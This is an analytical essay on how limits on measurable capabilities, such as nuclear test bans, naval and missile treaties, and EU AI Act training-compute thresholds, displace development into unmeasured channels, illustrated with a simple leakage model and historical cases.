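# How limits on measurable capabilities shift development elsewhere: nuclear test bans, chip controls and AI thresholds

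## What displacement means and how to measure it

Treaties and laws that limit a technology usually limit something an inspector can observe or count. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. Its text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), binds each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but leaves governments free to simulate explosions on computers. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of an AI model once the computation used to train it passes a set amount, but does not count the computation the finished model uses to answer questions. A government that wants reliable warheads can therefore spend more on simulation, and a developer that wants better answers can let a smaller model compute for longer on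 each question. Such a shift is called displacement when the rule causes it.

Both rules cover what is practical to check. During the test-ban negotiations, the delegations rejected a proposal to ban test preparations too. According to *Article I*, the American commentary on the treaty's first article, they rejected it because such a ban was unnecessary, too difficult to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The European Commission reasons similarly in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that nobody can precisely list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, whereas a developer can estimate its training computation fairly easily. The Commission concedes that training computation is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

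A *measured channel* is the activity or quantity that a rule limits because someone can observe or count it. An *unmeasured channel* is another way to reach the same capability that the rule does not count, either because its drafters omitted it or because nobody can observe it. Under the test ban, the measured channel is the nuclear explosion. The unmeasured channels include simulation and *subcritical experiments*, which drive nuclear material with explosives without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under the AI Act, the measured channel is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *Inference compute*, the operations a trained model uses each time it produces an answer, is mostly uncounted, although the European Commission does include computation spent on generating private data for training. *Beyond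 Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European threshold with its American and British counterparts and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. A rule that applies only when a company releases a product has a different unmeasured channel, *internal deployment*, which is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, before or without public release.

*Displacement* is a shift of effort, caused by the rule, from the measured channel to an unmeasured one. Growth in the unmeasured channel is not enough to show displacement, since that channel might have grown without the rule.

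### What displacement is not

A state that secretly sets off a small nuclear explosion is cheating, not moving to another channel, because it carries on in the measured channel and hides the fact. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment that used conventional explosives to imitate a "decoupled" nuclear test, one in an underground cavity large enough to muffle the shock. The experiment was meant to help the United States detect the kind of secret test that China has been accused of conducting. If the allegations are true, the remedy is better detection, but that would not limit simulation, which is lawful and which governments announce openly. AI developers could also cheat. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) raises the possibility that a developer might falsely claim to have spread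 its computation over several models, or to have wasted much of it. Such a developer would be misreporting the measured input and need not have changed how it works.

Moving to another jurisdiction changes the place and leaves the method alone. A company that trains the same model with the same computation in a country without a threshold is still using the measured channel, only out of the regulator's reach. The test ban anticipates this. A state that gives a corporation the money and technology for a nuclear explosion breaks the treaty, according to *Article I*, even if the explosion happens outside its territory. (Writers on climate policy call relocation of this kind "leakage". The leakage rate defined below is a different quantity.)

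*Efficiency progress* is the fall over time in the resources needed for a given capability, and it happens with or without a rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules that rely on computation, because developers need less computation each year for the same performance, so more capable models fit under a fixed threshold. To an outside observer, this can look the same as displacement. If a threshold leads developers to put more research into efficiency than they otherwise would, only the additional research is displacement, and the trend line doesn't show how much of the progress came from it.

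Shifts that rule-makers wanted are harder to distinguish from displacement, because the rule does cause them. President Clinton announced in August 1995, a year before the test ban opened for signature, that the United States would continue a range of work to keep its warheads safe and reliable. *Article I* lists computer modelling, laser-driven fusion and subcritical experiments among the permitted activities, and adds that every negotiating party understood this. A *compensating programme* is work in an unrestricted channel that a government promises in order to win domestic support for a limit. It regains capability as displacement does, but it is part of the bargain, so its success is not evidence that the rule failed, at least from the point of view of the government that made the promise.

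### A model with two inputs

Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 to divide between a measured input x and an unmeasured input y, each at a price of 1 per unit. If its capability is the square root of xy, it does best by spending 50 on each, which gives a capability of 50. Now suppose a rule caps x at 25.

If the developer changes nothing else, y stays at 50 and capability falls to √(25 × 50), or 35.4. If it moves the 25 it can no longer spend on x over to y, capability recovers to √(25 × 75), or 43.3. The *leakage rate* is the share of the capability lost to a limit that the developer regains by shifting effort to other channels:

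leakage rate = (43.3 − 35.4) / (50 − 35.4) = 54%

These results depend on combining the two inputs with a square root. The table changes only how the inputs combine and keeps the budget, prices and cap the same.

| Capability | Before the cap | Cap, no reallocation | Cap, with reallocation | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y)/2 | 50 | 37.5 | 50 | 100% |
| √(xy) | 50 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 54% |
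| 2xy/(x + y) | 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 25% |
| the smaller of x and y | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0% |

In the top row, a unit of y does exactly what a unit of x does, so the cap doesn't set the developer back. In the bottom row, each unit of x needs a unit of y to go with it, as a bolt needs a nut, and extra y is useless. The same cap on the same developer can therefore be useless or fully effective, depending on how well one input replaces the other. That is a property of the technology and can't be determined from the text of a rule.

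For AI the answer probably lies between the extremes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests approximating a system's capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute, though it acknowledges that the formula is imperfect. With equal weights, the formula ranks systems in the same order as √(xy). Ansari writes that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more compute per answer. That would be a hundredfold reduction in training compute, but the figure is an illustration and no measurement accompanies it.

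The leakage rate needs careful interpretation because it depends on the scale used for capability. If capability is the logarithm of √(xy) instead of √(xy) itself, the 54% becomes 58%. The rate depends much more on how tight the cap is. With the square-root formula, a mild cap of 45 leaks 90% and a severe cap of 5 leaks 17.5%, because it is easy to replace a few units of x and very hard to replace nearly all of them. Leakage under a mild limit is therefore a poor guide to leakage under a severe one. Leakage also falls when the substitute is more expensive. If every unit of y beyond the original 50 costs 2 instead of 1, the developer recovers only to 39.5, and leakage drops to 28%. Leakage cannot exceed 100% in this model because the developer had already found the best split before the limit was imposed. Real developers may not have, and a limit could push one of them into a better method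 that it had overlooked.

Many rules are not caps; the AI Act's threshold, for example, lets a developer go as high as it likes if it accepts the duties. Suppose that in the square-root case those duties take a fixed sum out of the budget and apply only when x exceeds 25. A developer that stays at 25 reaches 43.3. Exceeding 25 gives a better result if the duties cost less than 13.4, and a worse one if they cost more. When many developers choose to stay at the threshold, the result is *bunching*, an excess of cases just under the threshold compared with the number expected without it. Where the inputs are perfect substitutes, as in the top row of the table, even a trivial duty causes bunching.

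Efficiency progress shows why comparing output before and after a cap can mislead. Suppose that some years after the cap, a better technique doubles what each unit of x achieves. The capped developer's 25 units of x now achieve what 50 did before, so it reaches √(50 × 75), or 61.2. Without the cap it would have reached 70.7, so the cap still holds it about 13% below what it could have done, and the leakage rate is still 54%. An observer who compared 61.2 only with the 50 the developer had before the rule might conclude that the cap had failed.

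### Goodhart's law and the multitask problem

Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart's work on British monetary policy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording as saying that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the pattern may be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In the budget model, the cap breaks such a pattern. Before the cap, all developers split their money evenly, whatever their budget, so the measured input matched capability exactly, and 50 units of x went with a capability of 50. After the cap, the measured input is 25 but capability is 43.3. A regulator who still relies on the old relation will infer a capability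 of 25 and greatly overestimate the limit's effect.

At the end of 1973, Goodhart helped devise the "corset", a scheme that penalised British banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* concludes that the corset largely contained the growth of wholesale deposits but tended to divert banking business into other channels. According to a harsher statement in Parliament (Hansard, 1981), the corset only made the published money figures artificially low, and they were artificially high for a time after it was abolished. Similarly, removing the cap in the budget model doubles x from 25 to 50 but raises capability by only 15%. The statement in Parliament also described the corset's distortions as impossible to measure accurately, which is a reason to doubt any precise leakage rate for a historical case.

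Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how hard an employer should press on the part of a job that it can measure. Their example is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which in the model nothing can. The best reward per unit of measured performance is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task's burden grows as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator lowers the reward when the test is noisy (σ₁²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r). The displacement term, B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, is the value the employer loses as effort shifts away from the unmeasured task. If the tasks compete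 for the teacher's effort, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward shrinks. In a related model, where the unmeasured task is indispensable and a worker will do some work without a bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model rewards a measured activity, whereas a treaty restricts one, so their result does not carry over directly. Their model adds a second decision-maker to the budget model, a regulator who must consider the effect on y when choosing how strictly to limit x. If the unmeasured channel is the more dangerous of the two, a strict limit on the measured one can do more harm than a loose one. The multitask model also exposes the budget model's assumption that the developer must spend on y whatever it saves on x. In the multitask formula, C₁₂ can be negative, meaning that work on one task makes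 the other easier, and a limit on x would then reduce y as well. Even in the bottom row of the table, a developer free to keep unspent money would buy only 25 units of y. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer that cannot measure one task well can restrict the activities that compete with it. Similarly, a regulator could limit the unmeasured channel by cruder means, if any are available.

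### Four questions for each case

1. **What did the rule cap?** The exact unit matters: the explosion or the weapon, the training run or the model in use. So does the difference between a true cap and a threshold that only brings duties.

2. **What replaced it, and at what cost?** A substitute that costs twice as much, takes ten years to build or answers only some of the old questions gives a lower leakage rate than one that is ready on the shelf.

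3. **What would have happened anyway?** Programmes that began before the rule, efficiency progress and ordinary growth in budgets all have to come out of the total before what remains counts as displacement. Useful evidence includes the timing of decisions, the behaviour of actors outside the rule, and bunching where there is a threshold.

4. **Did total capability still fall?** The comparison is with the capability that would have existed without the rule, not with the year before it. Any leakage rate under 100% means that the limit took something away, even if effort visibly moved. Few historical cases come with an agreed scale of capability, so often the evidence will support a direction and a rough size but no percentage.

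## Limits on battleships and on missile launchers

In 1922 the five leading naval powers limited their battleships, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. Each agreement capped the most powerful weapon its signatories had and left related weapons unrestricted. Both have a reputation for shifting an arms race to other weapons instead of slowing it. The cruisers of the 1920s partly support that view, but the multiple-warhead missiles of the 1970s mostly do not, because the United States was already deploying them before it signed.

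### The Washington treaty of 1922

At the end of the First World War, the American, British and Japanese navies were heading for a building race. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history site, describes a Japanese programme of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and American talk of a fleet larger than Britain's. Britain would normally have outbuilt both countries, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the three powers to Washington in November 1921, along with France and Italy. He proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had, and limit every other type of warship on similar lines.

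The 1922 naval treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty also allowed the United States and the British Empire 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers each, Japan 81,000, and France and Italy 60,000 each. It limited other surface warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship, but did not limit how many a navy could build.

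The powers left the numbers of cruisers and submarines unlimited because, in each case, at least one of them wanted the freedom to build them. Britain believed that it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the negotiators eventually dropped any limit on numbers. Verification was not the obstacle, since cruisers are as easy to count as battleships. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, but France refused. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* (1927) notes that France was not alone in this.

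The treaty also had to define tonnage. The American delegates objected to counting fuel, because their ships had to cross the Pacific and would have had to give up guns or armour to carry more of it. The treaty therefore used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with crew, weapons, ammunition and stores aboard. This excluded fuel and reserve water for the boilers, so no ship ever went to sea at its standard displacement.

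### Did the treaty cause the cruiser race?

Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, studied the naval treaties in 1971 as a precedent for the missile talks then under way. *The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974) quotes Bull's conclusion that the Washington agreement "channelled competition" into cruisers, destroyers and submarines. According to Bull, by early 1924 every signatory had begun building cruisers as large as the treaty permitted, and between 1927 and 1929 the rivalry in cruisers seriously strained relations between Britain and the United States.

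The best evidence for Bull is the size of the ships. The negotiators based the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on an existing British design, the Hawkins class, and it soon became the standard for what sailors called "treaty cruisers". The first American treaty cruiser, the *Pensacola*, had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States declared that it expected to complete fifteen cruisers with 8-inch guns by 1935, with a total of 150,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 each. The treaty also set the first limits on the number of such ships, and its allowances for Britain and Japan averaged only slightly less per ship.

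| Standard tons allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000, in 18 ships | 146,800, in 15 ships | 108,400, in 12 ships |
| Average size of those cruisers | 10,000 | 9,787 | 9,033 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
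| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The 1930 figures are ceilings for the end of 1936, not counts of ships afloat, but they show bunching at a number diplomats had chosen. Without the treaty, three navies with different oceans to cover would have had no particular reason to settle on the same weight of ship.

The number of cruisers is harder to attribute to the treaty. Britain wanted its 70 before battleships were limited, and cruisers also did work that battleships were no use for. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argues that a navy needed a cruiser to hunt each enemy light cruiser on the trade routes, and that neither fifteen nor twenty-five heavy cruisers would be enough against a navy of equal strength. A navy with that task would have wanted many cruisers even without limits on battleships. The treaty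 probably freed some money for cruisers and certainly shaped their design, but part of the race that Bull describes would have happened anyway.

Whatever its cause, the cruiser building did not make up for the capital ships that the treaty had removed. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (2012), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the ten-year "holiday" in battleship building a fiction, because competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. Yet Krepon also reports that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships under the treaty, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, a total of 1.78 million tons. The London treaty allowed the same three navies a combined 435,200 tons of 8-inch cruisers, about a quarter as much, and a cruiser with 8-inch guns was no match for a battleship with 16-inch ones.

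The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, since the tonnage given up included old ships and ships that existed only as plans. Krepon himself writes that neither the American public nor Congress would have supported a vigorous naval build-up. In a discussion below the *Washington Naval Treaty* article, Naval Gazing's author argues that Britain mostly received diplomatic credit for cuts it would have made anyway. The treaty therefore reduced capability by less than the full 1.78 million tons. The reduction would still have to be far smaller than that for the cruisers to make up for it.

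### Aircraft carriers

The treaty capped aircraft carriers as well as battleships, which is hard to square with a popular account that it created the carrier by forcing admirals who could no longer have battleships to try something new. It treated carriers as an established type that was changing fast. It classed all carriers in existence or under construction in November 1921 as "experimental" and let their owners replace them at any age. It also allowed navies to add 3,000 tons to an old battleship for protection against air and submarine attack, so the delegates already took aircraft seriously as a threat to battleships.

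The treaty did help carriers in one way, by letting each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. These could be as large as 33,000 tons each, compared with the normal carrier limit of 27,000. The United States converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. On paper, the two American ships took up nearly half of the country's carrier allowance. Their actual share was larger, because each displaced 36,000 tons. The navy listed them at 33,000 by claiming a 3,000-ton allowance meant for protecting older ships.

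So the treaty gave both navies large hulls for carriers cheaply and early. Without it, those hulls would probably have become capital ships, and the first big carriers might have come later or been smaller. This is a reasonable case that the treaty shifted development toward carriers for four ships, but not for carrier aviation as a whole, which had begun before the conference and which the treaty restricted from then on.

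The 1922 definition also covered only carriers of more than 10,000 tons, so a navy could build smaller ones without using its allowance. The London treaty ended this by counting every ship designed solely to carry aircraft, whatever its displacement. It still let navies fit landing decks to up to a quarter of their cruiser tonnage without counting those cruisers as carriers.

### Closing the gap in 1930

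The naval powers did try to limit the classes of ship they had left open to competition. President Coolidge called a conference in Geneva in 1927, but the delegations arrived with sharply different plans (Naval Gazing, 2019). The Americans proposed applying the battleship ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Their suggested limit of about 250,000 tons of cruisers happened to fit the number they were planning to buy, so it would not have constrained them. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) presents the whole period as an effort to extend the limits amid Anglo-American rivalry and, later, threats from Japan and Germany.

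In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan finally agreed on tonnage limits for all three types. They also extended the pause in battleship building to 1936 and agreed to dispose of nine more capital ships between them. France and Italy did not accept the new limits on smaller ships, so an "escalator" clause let any of the three signatories to those limits exceed its allowance if shipbuilding by a country outside the agreement endangered its security. The other two could then increase theirs in proportion.

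The limits on cruisers shifted ship design again. The treaty limited the number of cruisers a navy could have with guns above 6.1 inches. For cruisers with smaller guns, it set only a total tonnage, which a navy could divide among ships as it chose, up to the old ceiling of 10,000 tons per ship. While navies could build as many 8-inch cruisers as they liked, they had little reason to put 6-inch guns on a 10,000-ton hull. Once a navy had used up its allowance of 8-inch cruisers, a large cruiser with 6-inch guns was the obvious next design.

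The treaty allowed the United States to build 15,166 tons of cruisers with smaller guns in place of each of its last three 8-inch cruisers. Since the 8-inch ships averaged 10,000 tons, this made a ton of heavy cruiser equivalent to about one and a half tons of light cruiser. The rate was a diplomatic compromise, not a measurement of fighting power, but few cases of displaced development have an exchange rate that the parties themselves wrote down. In the budget model, it corresponds to a substitute that costs 50% more, which keeps leakage below 100% even if the ships are otherwise interchangeable.

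Japan's Mogami class shows both a shift in development and cheating. Naval Gazing calls these cruisers probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit, and a reader's comment on the site adds that their 6-inch turrets sat on rings the same size as those for 8-inch turrets. Building a large ship with 6-inch guns was a lawful response to the new rule, but hiding its real weight was a breach. The turret rings were preparation for a time when the rule would no longer apply. According to the site's author, a navy could conceal perhaps 30% extra weight by reporting a false draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), but much more than that would have been visible.

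The London limits may not have restricted the size of the American fleet. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation, wrote in his memoirs that Congress and the President, with public support, prevented the building of warships in the following years, and not the treaty. Krepon adds that in 1936, the treaty's last year, the United States did not plan to reach the permitted strength before 1942. A limit cannot shift a navy's effort elsewhere if the navy does not intend to reach it. The treaty can therefore explain the mix of cruisers that the Americans chose, since the limit on 8-inch ships did constrain them, but not the small size of their fleet.

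### SALT I and the multiple warhead

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences that could shoot down incoming missiles. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes in submarines) but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Deborah Shapley (1980), in an essay on arms control in *Daedalus*, explains that treaties of this period could limit only weapons large enough for satellites to count, and warheads were too small.

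The MIRV, or "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle", made use of this. A missile lifts a "bus", which then releases several warheads towards different targets. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, so they could deliver 1,650 warheads instead of 550. Larger missiles could carry more warheads. The Soviet Union flight-tested its SS-18 with fourteen, and American officials thought its nose cone had room for as many as forty.

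The two countries together had 6,500 nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979, not counting stockpiles. SALT II, the follow-up treaty that President Carter was trying to get through the Senate when Shapley wrote, would have let the total rise to between 22,500 and 24,400 by 1985. These figures show that the launcher limit had little to do with the number of warheads, but not that it increased the number, because the first twelve years of growth came before SALT I.

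Accuracy improved as well. Engineers measure it by "circular error probable", the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads should land. For Minuteman II, which the United States deployed in the 1960s, the radius was 2,000 feet. It was 1,020 feet for Minuteman III, and a programming change that cost $4 million for all 550 missiles reduced it to 600 feet, which shrank the area of the circle by about two thirds. Shapley calls this kind of gradual improvement "technology creep" and attributes it to scientists promoting their work, programme managers wanting to test improvements, and armed services wanting the latest version of what they have, all motives that can exist without a treaty.

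The main problem with calling MIRVs displacement is that the United States deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, two years before the freeze. It originally wanted them because many warheads could overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union might build. The ABM Treaty largely removed that reason, but the United States kept the missiles. By then, Shapley writes, MIRVs had become an example of American superiority that could help persuade the Senate to approve SALT I, and Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations, decided not to try for a ban.

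The timing of the Soviet program fits displacement better. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs after SALT I and deployed them in 1975. But it was following an American lead, its design bureaus kept improving each missile after it entered service, and it would have had strong reasons to match the United States without any agreement. Shapley complains that American restraint could have stopped or delayed the sequence, but this compares SALT I with a better treaty that also covered MIRVs. Showing displacement requires comparing SALT I with no treaty, and the case against SALT I is much weaker on that comparison. The launcher freeze may still have made MIRVs more attractive, since a government that cannot add missiles has more reason to add warheads to those it has, but the size of this effect is unknown.

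Gray took the harsher view soon after SALT I. He wrote that the available evidence, together with the naval precedent, suggested that the agreement had encouraged the technological arms race, though he conceded that data on its effects were still missing.

### The price of military support

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, asked for three "assurances" in return for supporting SALT I, much as their predecessors had asked for safeguards with the 1963 test ban. Gray quotes two of them from the Senate hearings. One, headed "Aggressive Improvements and Modernization Programs", was that the government would "maximize strategic capabilities within the constraints" of the agreements and prepare for a rapid build-up in case they collapsed. The other was that it would pursue vigorous research and development to maintain technological superiority. Senator Fulbright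 voiced concern at the hearings, and Gray found his concern easy to understand.

This was a compensating programme, and its link to the treaty is unusually explicit because the chiefs named the agreements and asked for everything they still allowed. It is uncertain how much of the modernisation would have happened anyway. A service that wanted better missiles in 1972 would have asked for them without SALT I, though its case for funding might have been weaker.

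### A model of treaties and weapons research

The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator tried in 1981 to show that the pattern was general. In their model, defence bureaus divide their money between buying existing weapons and researching new ones, and a treaty restricts the purchases but not the research. Two theorems identify the conditions under which such a treaty leads to new weapons technology and to higher military spending. Brito and Intriligator concluded that treaties like SALT I would generally speed up the qualitative arms race, the competition to have better weapons rather than more of them, and that both sides might spend more and be less secure.

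A much simpler example of the same choice, with invented numbers, shows what such a result depends on. Suppose that a bureau spends 80 on launchers and 20 on research, and that each unit of research later leads the legislature to spend another 1.5 on building what the researchers have designed. Total spending is 80 + 20 + 30 = 130. A treaty now cuts launcher purchases to 50, which frees 30. If the bureau keeps a share *s* of that money for research and the treasury takes back the rest, research becomes 20 + 30*s* and

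total spending = 50 + 2.5 × (20 + 30*s*) = 100 + 75*s*

Research rises if the bureau keeps any of the freed money, but total spending rises only if it keeps more than 40%. Total spending rises from 130 to 175 if the bureau keeps all the money, and falls to 100 if the treasury takes it all back. More generally, if the bureau keeps a share *s* of the freed money and each unit of research leads to *k* units of later spending, the treaty raises total spending when *s*(1 + *k*) is greater than 1.

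The result fails if the legislature takes back the savings or refuses to build the new designs. It also fails if the treaty covers the new weapon. A ban on MIRVs, for example, would have reduced what research money could achieve, whatever the bureau wanted. The two kinds of spending may also depend on each other, because a MIRV needs a missile to carry it. A freeze on launchers leaves plenty of missiles to improve, whereas deep cuts would have reduced the number of warheads that the same technology could deliver.

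Much of this depends on how far bureaus control their own budgets. Mackay (1981), in *Strategic arms limitation treaties and innovations in weapons technology*, a comment on the paper under the same title in the same journal issue, called it "ambitious and provocative" and listed the lack of a satisfactory theory of how executives, legislatures and bureaucracies interact among the major shortcomings of political economy. Gray had already suspected that analysts exaggerated the freedom of defence bureaucracies, and doubted that an account based on Washington would apply to governments with more directive leadership. In the example above, the Joint Chiefs' assurances amount to a demand for a high *s*. The chiefs had to bargain for it, which suggests they did not expect to keep the money automatically.

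Spending figures do not settle the matter. Shapley reports that American military spending more than doubled between 1960 and 1979, but the figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the period began long before SALT I.

### Politics as the cause

Some scholars deny that limits or bureaucracies drive the qualitative race. In *Controlling the Qualitative Arms Race*, Bruvold and Lakoff (1990) argue that politics matters more than any of the usual explanations, including rivalry between states, bureaucratic interests, economic interests and the momentum of technology. Their case is President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences against missiles. They argue that governments with the political will could control the quality of weapons too. On this view, SALT I did not limit MIRVs because leaders did not want it to, and Kissinger's decision supports this view.

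American leaders also limited the quality of their missiles without a treaty. In the late 1960s they decided not to deploy more than 550 Minuteman IIIs, because the Soviet Union might think a larger force was designed to strike first. In 1974 and 1975, Congress cut back work on precise guidance for submarine missiles for the same reason. Neither decision fits a model in which a bureau can freely move money into research when it cannot spend it on more weapons.

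A shift from numbers to quality can also be welcome. Huntington, in *Arms Races* (1958), thought a qualitative race might be a "most desirable form of competition" between the United States and the Soviet Union, at least compared with the limited wars they might otherwise fight. A government that agreed with him would have considered a treaty successful if it led to better missiles instead of more missiles.

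Political control worked best where leaders could see what they were deciding. The limit of 550 Minuteman IIIs held, but their accuracy kept improving through changes as small as the $4 million reprogramming. By 1980, as Shapley observed, the United States was acquiring what looked like a first-strike force, contrary to its official doctrine.

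## The 1963 test ban and the 150-kiloton limit

A test ban limits the experiments that show designers whether a weapon works, whereas the agreements on ships and launchers limited the weapons themselves. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the first test ban, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It outlaws nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. In 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed to limit the yield (the energy released) of underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

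### Why the 1963 ban left out underground tests

The negotiators had hoped to ban every test but could not agree on how to verify a ban underground (National Security Archive, 2013). An explosion in the open air releases particles that another country's aircraft can collect, but a well-buried one may be detectable only by its seismic waves, and in 1963 seismologists could not reliably tell small explosions from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many visits as the Americans asked for. The research that made it possible to identify explosions down to 10 or 15 kilotons was done between 1965 and 1970, too late for the treaty, according to *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987).

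Public pressure for a ban came mostly from fear of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, released more than twice the expected energy, and its fallout gave 23 Japanese fishermen radiation sickness. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, traces the first proposals for a test ban to this accident and a similar Soviet one. Banning tests in the air addressed the fear of fallout but left the dispute over inspectors unresolved.

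### Testing after 1963

The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the treaty conditional on four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better means of detecting other countries' tests. President Kennedy accepted these terms, and the Senate approved the treaty in September. American underground testing after 1963 was therefore partly meant to compensate for the treaty's limits.

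Both countries tested at a record rate in 1962, when the United States carried out about 95 tests and the Soviet Union about 80. In 1964, the first full year under the treaty, the United States carried out about 45 and the Soviet Union about 10, all underground. The Soviet Union changed its method more, because it had done nearly all its 1962 testing in the atmosphere. The United States had already done more than half of its 1962 testing underground, so some of the later American programme would have gone ahead without a treaty. The drop is weak evidence of restraint, because 1962 followed a pause of almost three years and both governments were catching up. The Office of Technology Assessment charted testing each year from 1945 to 1987 and concluded that the test treaties had not reduced the amount of testing.

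France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, which gives some idea of what the superpowers might have done without it. A Chinese official told American diplomats in 1980 that China would have to continue until it could test underground. The State Department put the extra cost of moving a French test series underground at 15 to 20 million dollars, according to a document in the National Security Archive collection. Underground testing therefore took money and skill, but the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of both.

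Underground testing worked well for designing warheads. Evernden and Marsh write that the United States developed its sophisticated warheads from 1965 to 1974, when all its tests were underground, and that warhead design advanced little afterwards.

### What underground tests could not replace

Underground tests cannot show what a nuclear explosion does to the surrounding air, so the Pentagon collected this information from French tests in the Pacific. In 1973 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs proposed using helicopters to send radar signals through a French mushroom cloud, because designers of missile defences needed to know how radar would perform in a nuclear war. The State Department had objected to the monitoring a year earlier, arguing that it might amount to taking part in a banned test, but Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, overruled it. The Pentagon's effort suggests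 that underground testing was not a good substitute for this part of the lost capability.

Finding a place for large underground tests was also difficult, at least for the United States. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that large underground explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas. The alternative was Amchitka, an island off Alaska, where tests met political and environmental objections. The Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, where American analysts thought it had tested underground at up to about 3,000 kilotons.

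People who cared chiefly about fallout could regard moving tests underground as the purpose of the treaty. By that measure it succeeded, though imperfectly, because underground tests sometimes leaked. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and Canada detected particles from it. The United States stopped testing for six months to improve its containment. Soviet tests continued to leak, and an American official counted six leaks in the year to December 1971. The two governments protested to each other privately and mostly kept the incidents out of the newspapers, since publicity would have strengthened opposition to all testing. But neither resumed testing in the open air, which had been the main source of fallout. The treaty did much less for those who had hoped it would slow the development of new warheads.

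### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

In early 1974 the Soviet Union proposed banning all tests. President Nixon and Kissinger refused, but they needed an agreement to sign at the Moscow summit that summer, so they accepted a limit on the size of tests. The first idea was to ban explosions above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which in hard rock in Nevada corresponds to only 10 or 15 kilotons. Soviet negotiators then suggested stating the limit as a yield and offered to exchange geological data so that each side could better estimate the other's yields. Kissinger's advisers objected that a device could release 25% more energy than its designers intended, but the American agencies soon accepted the change.

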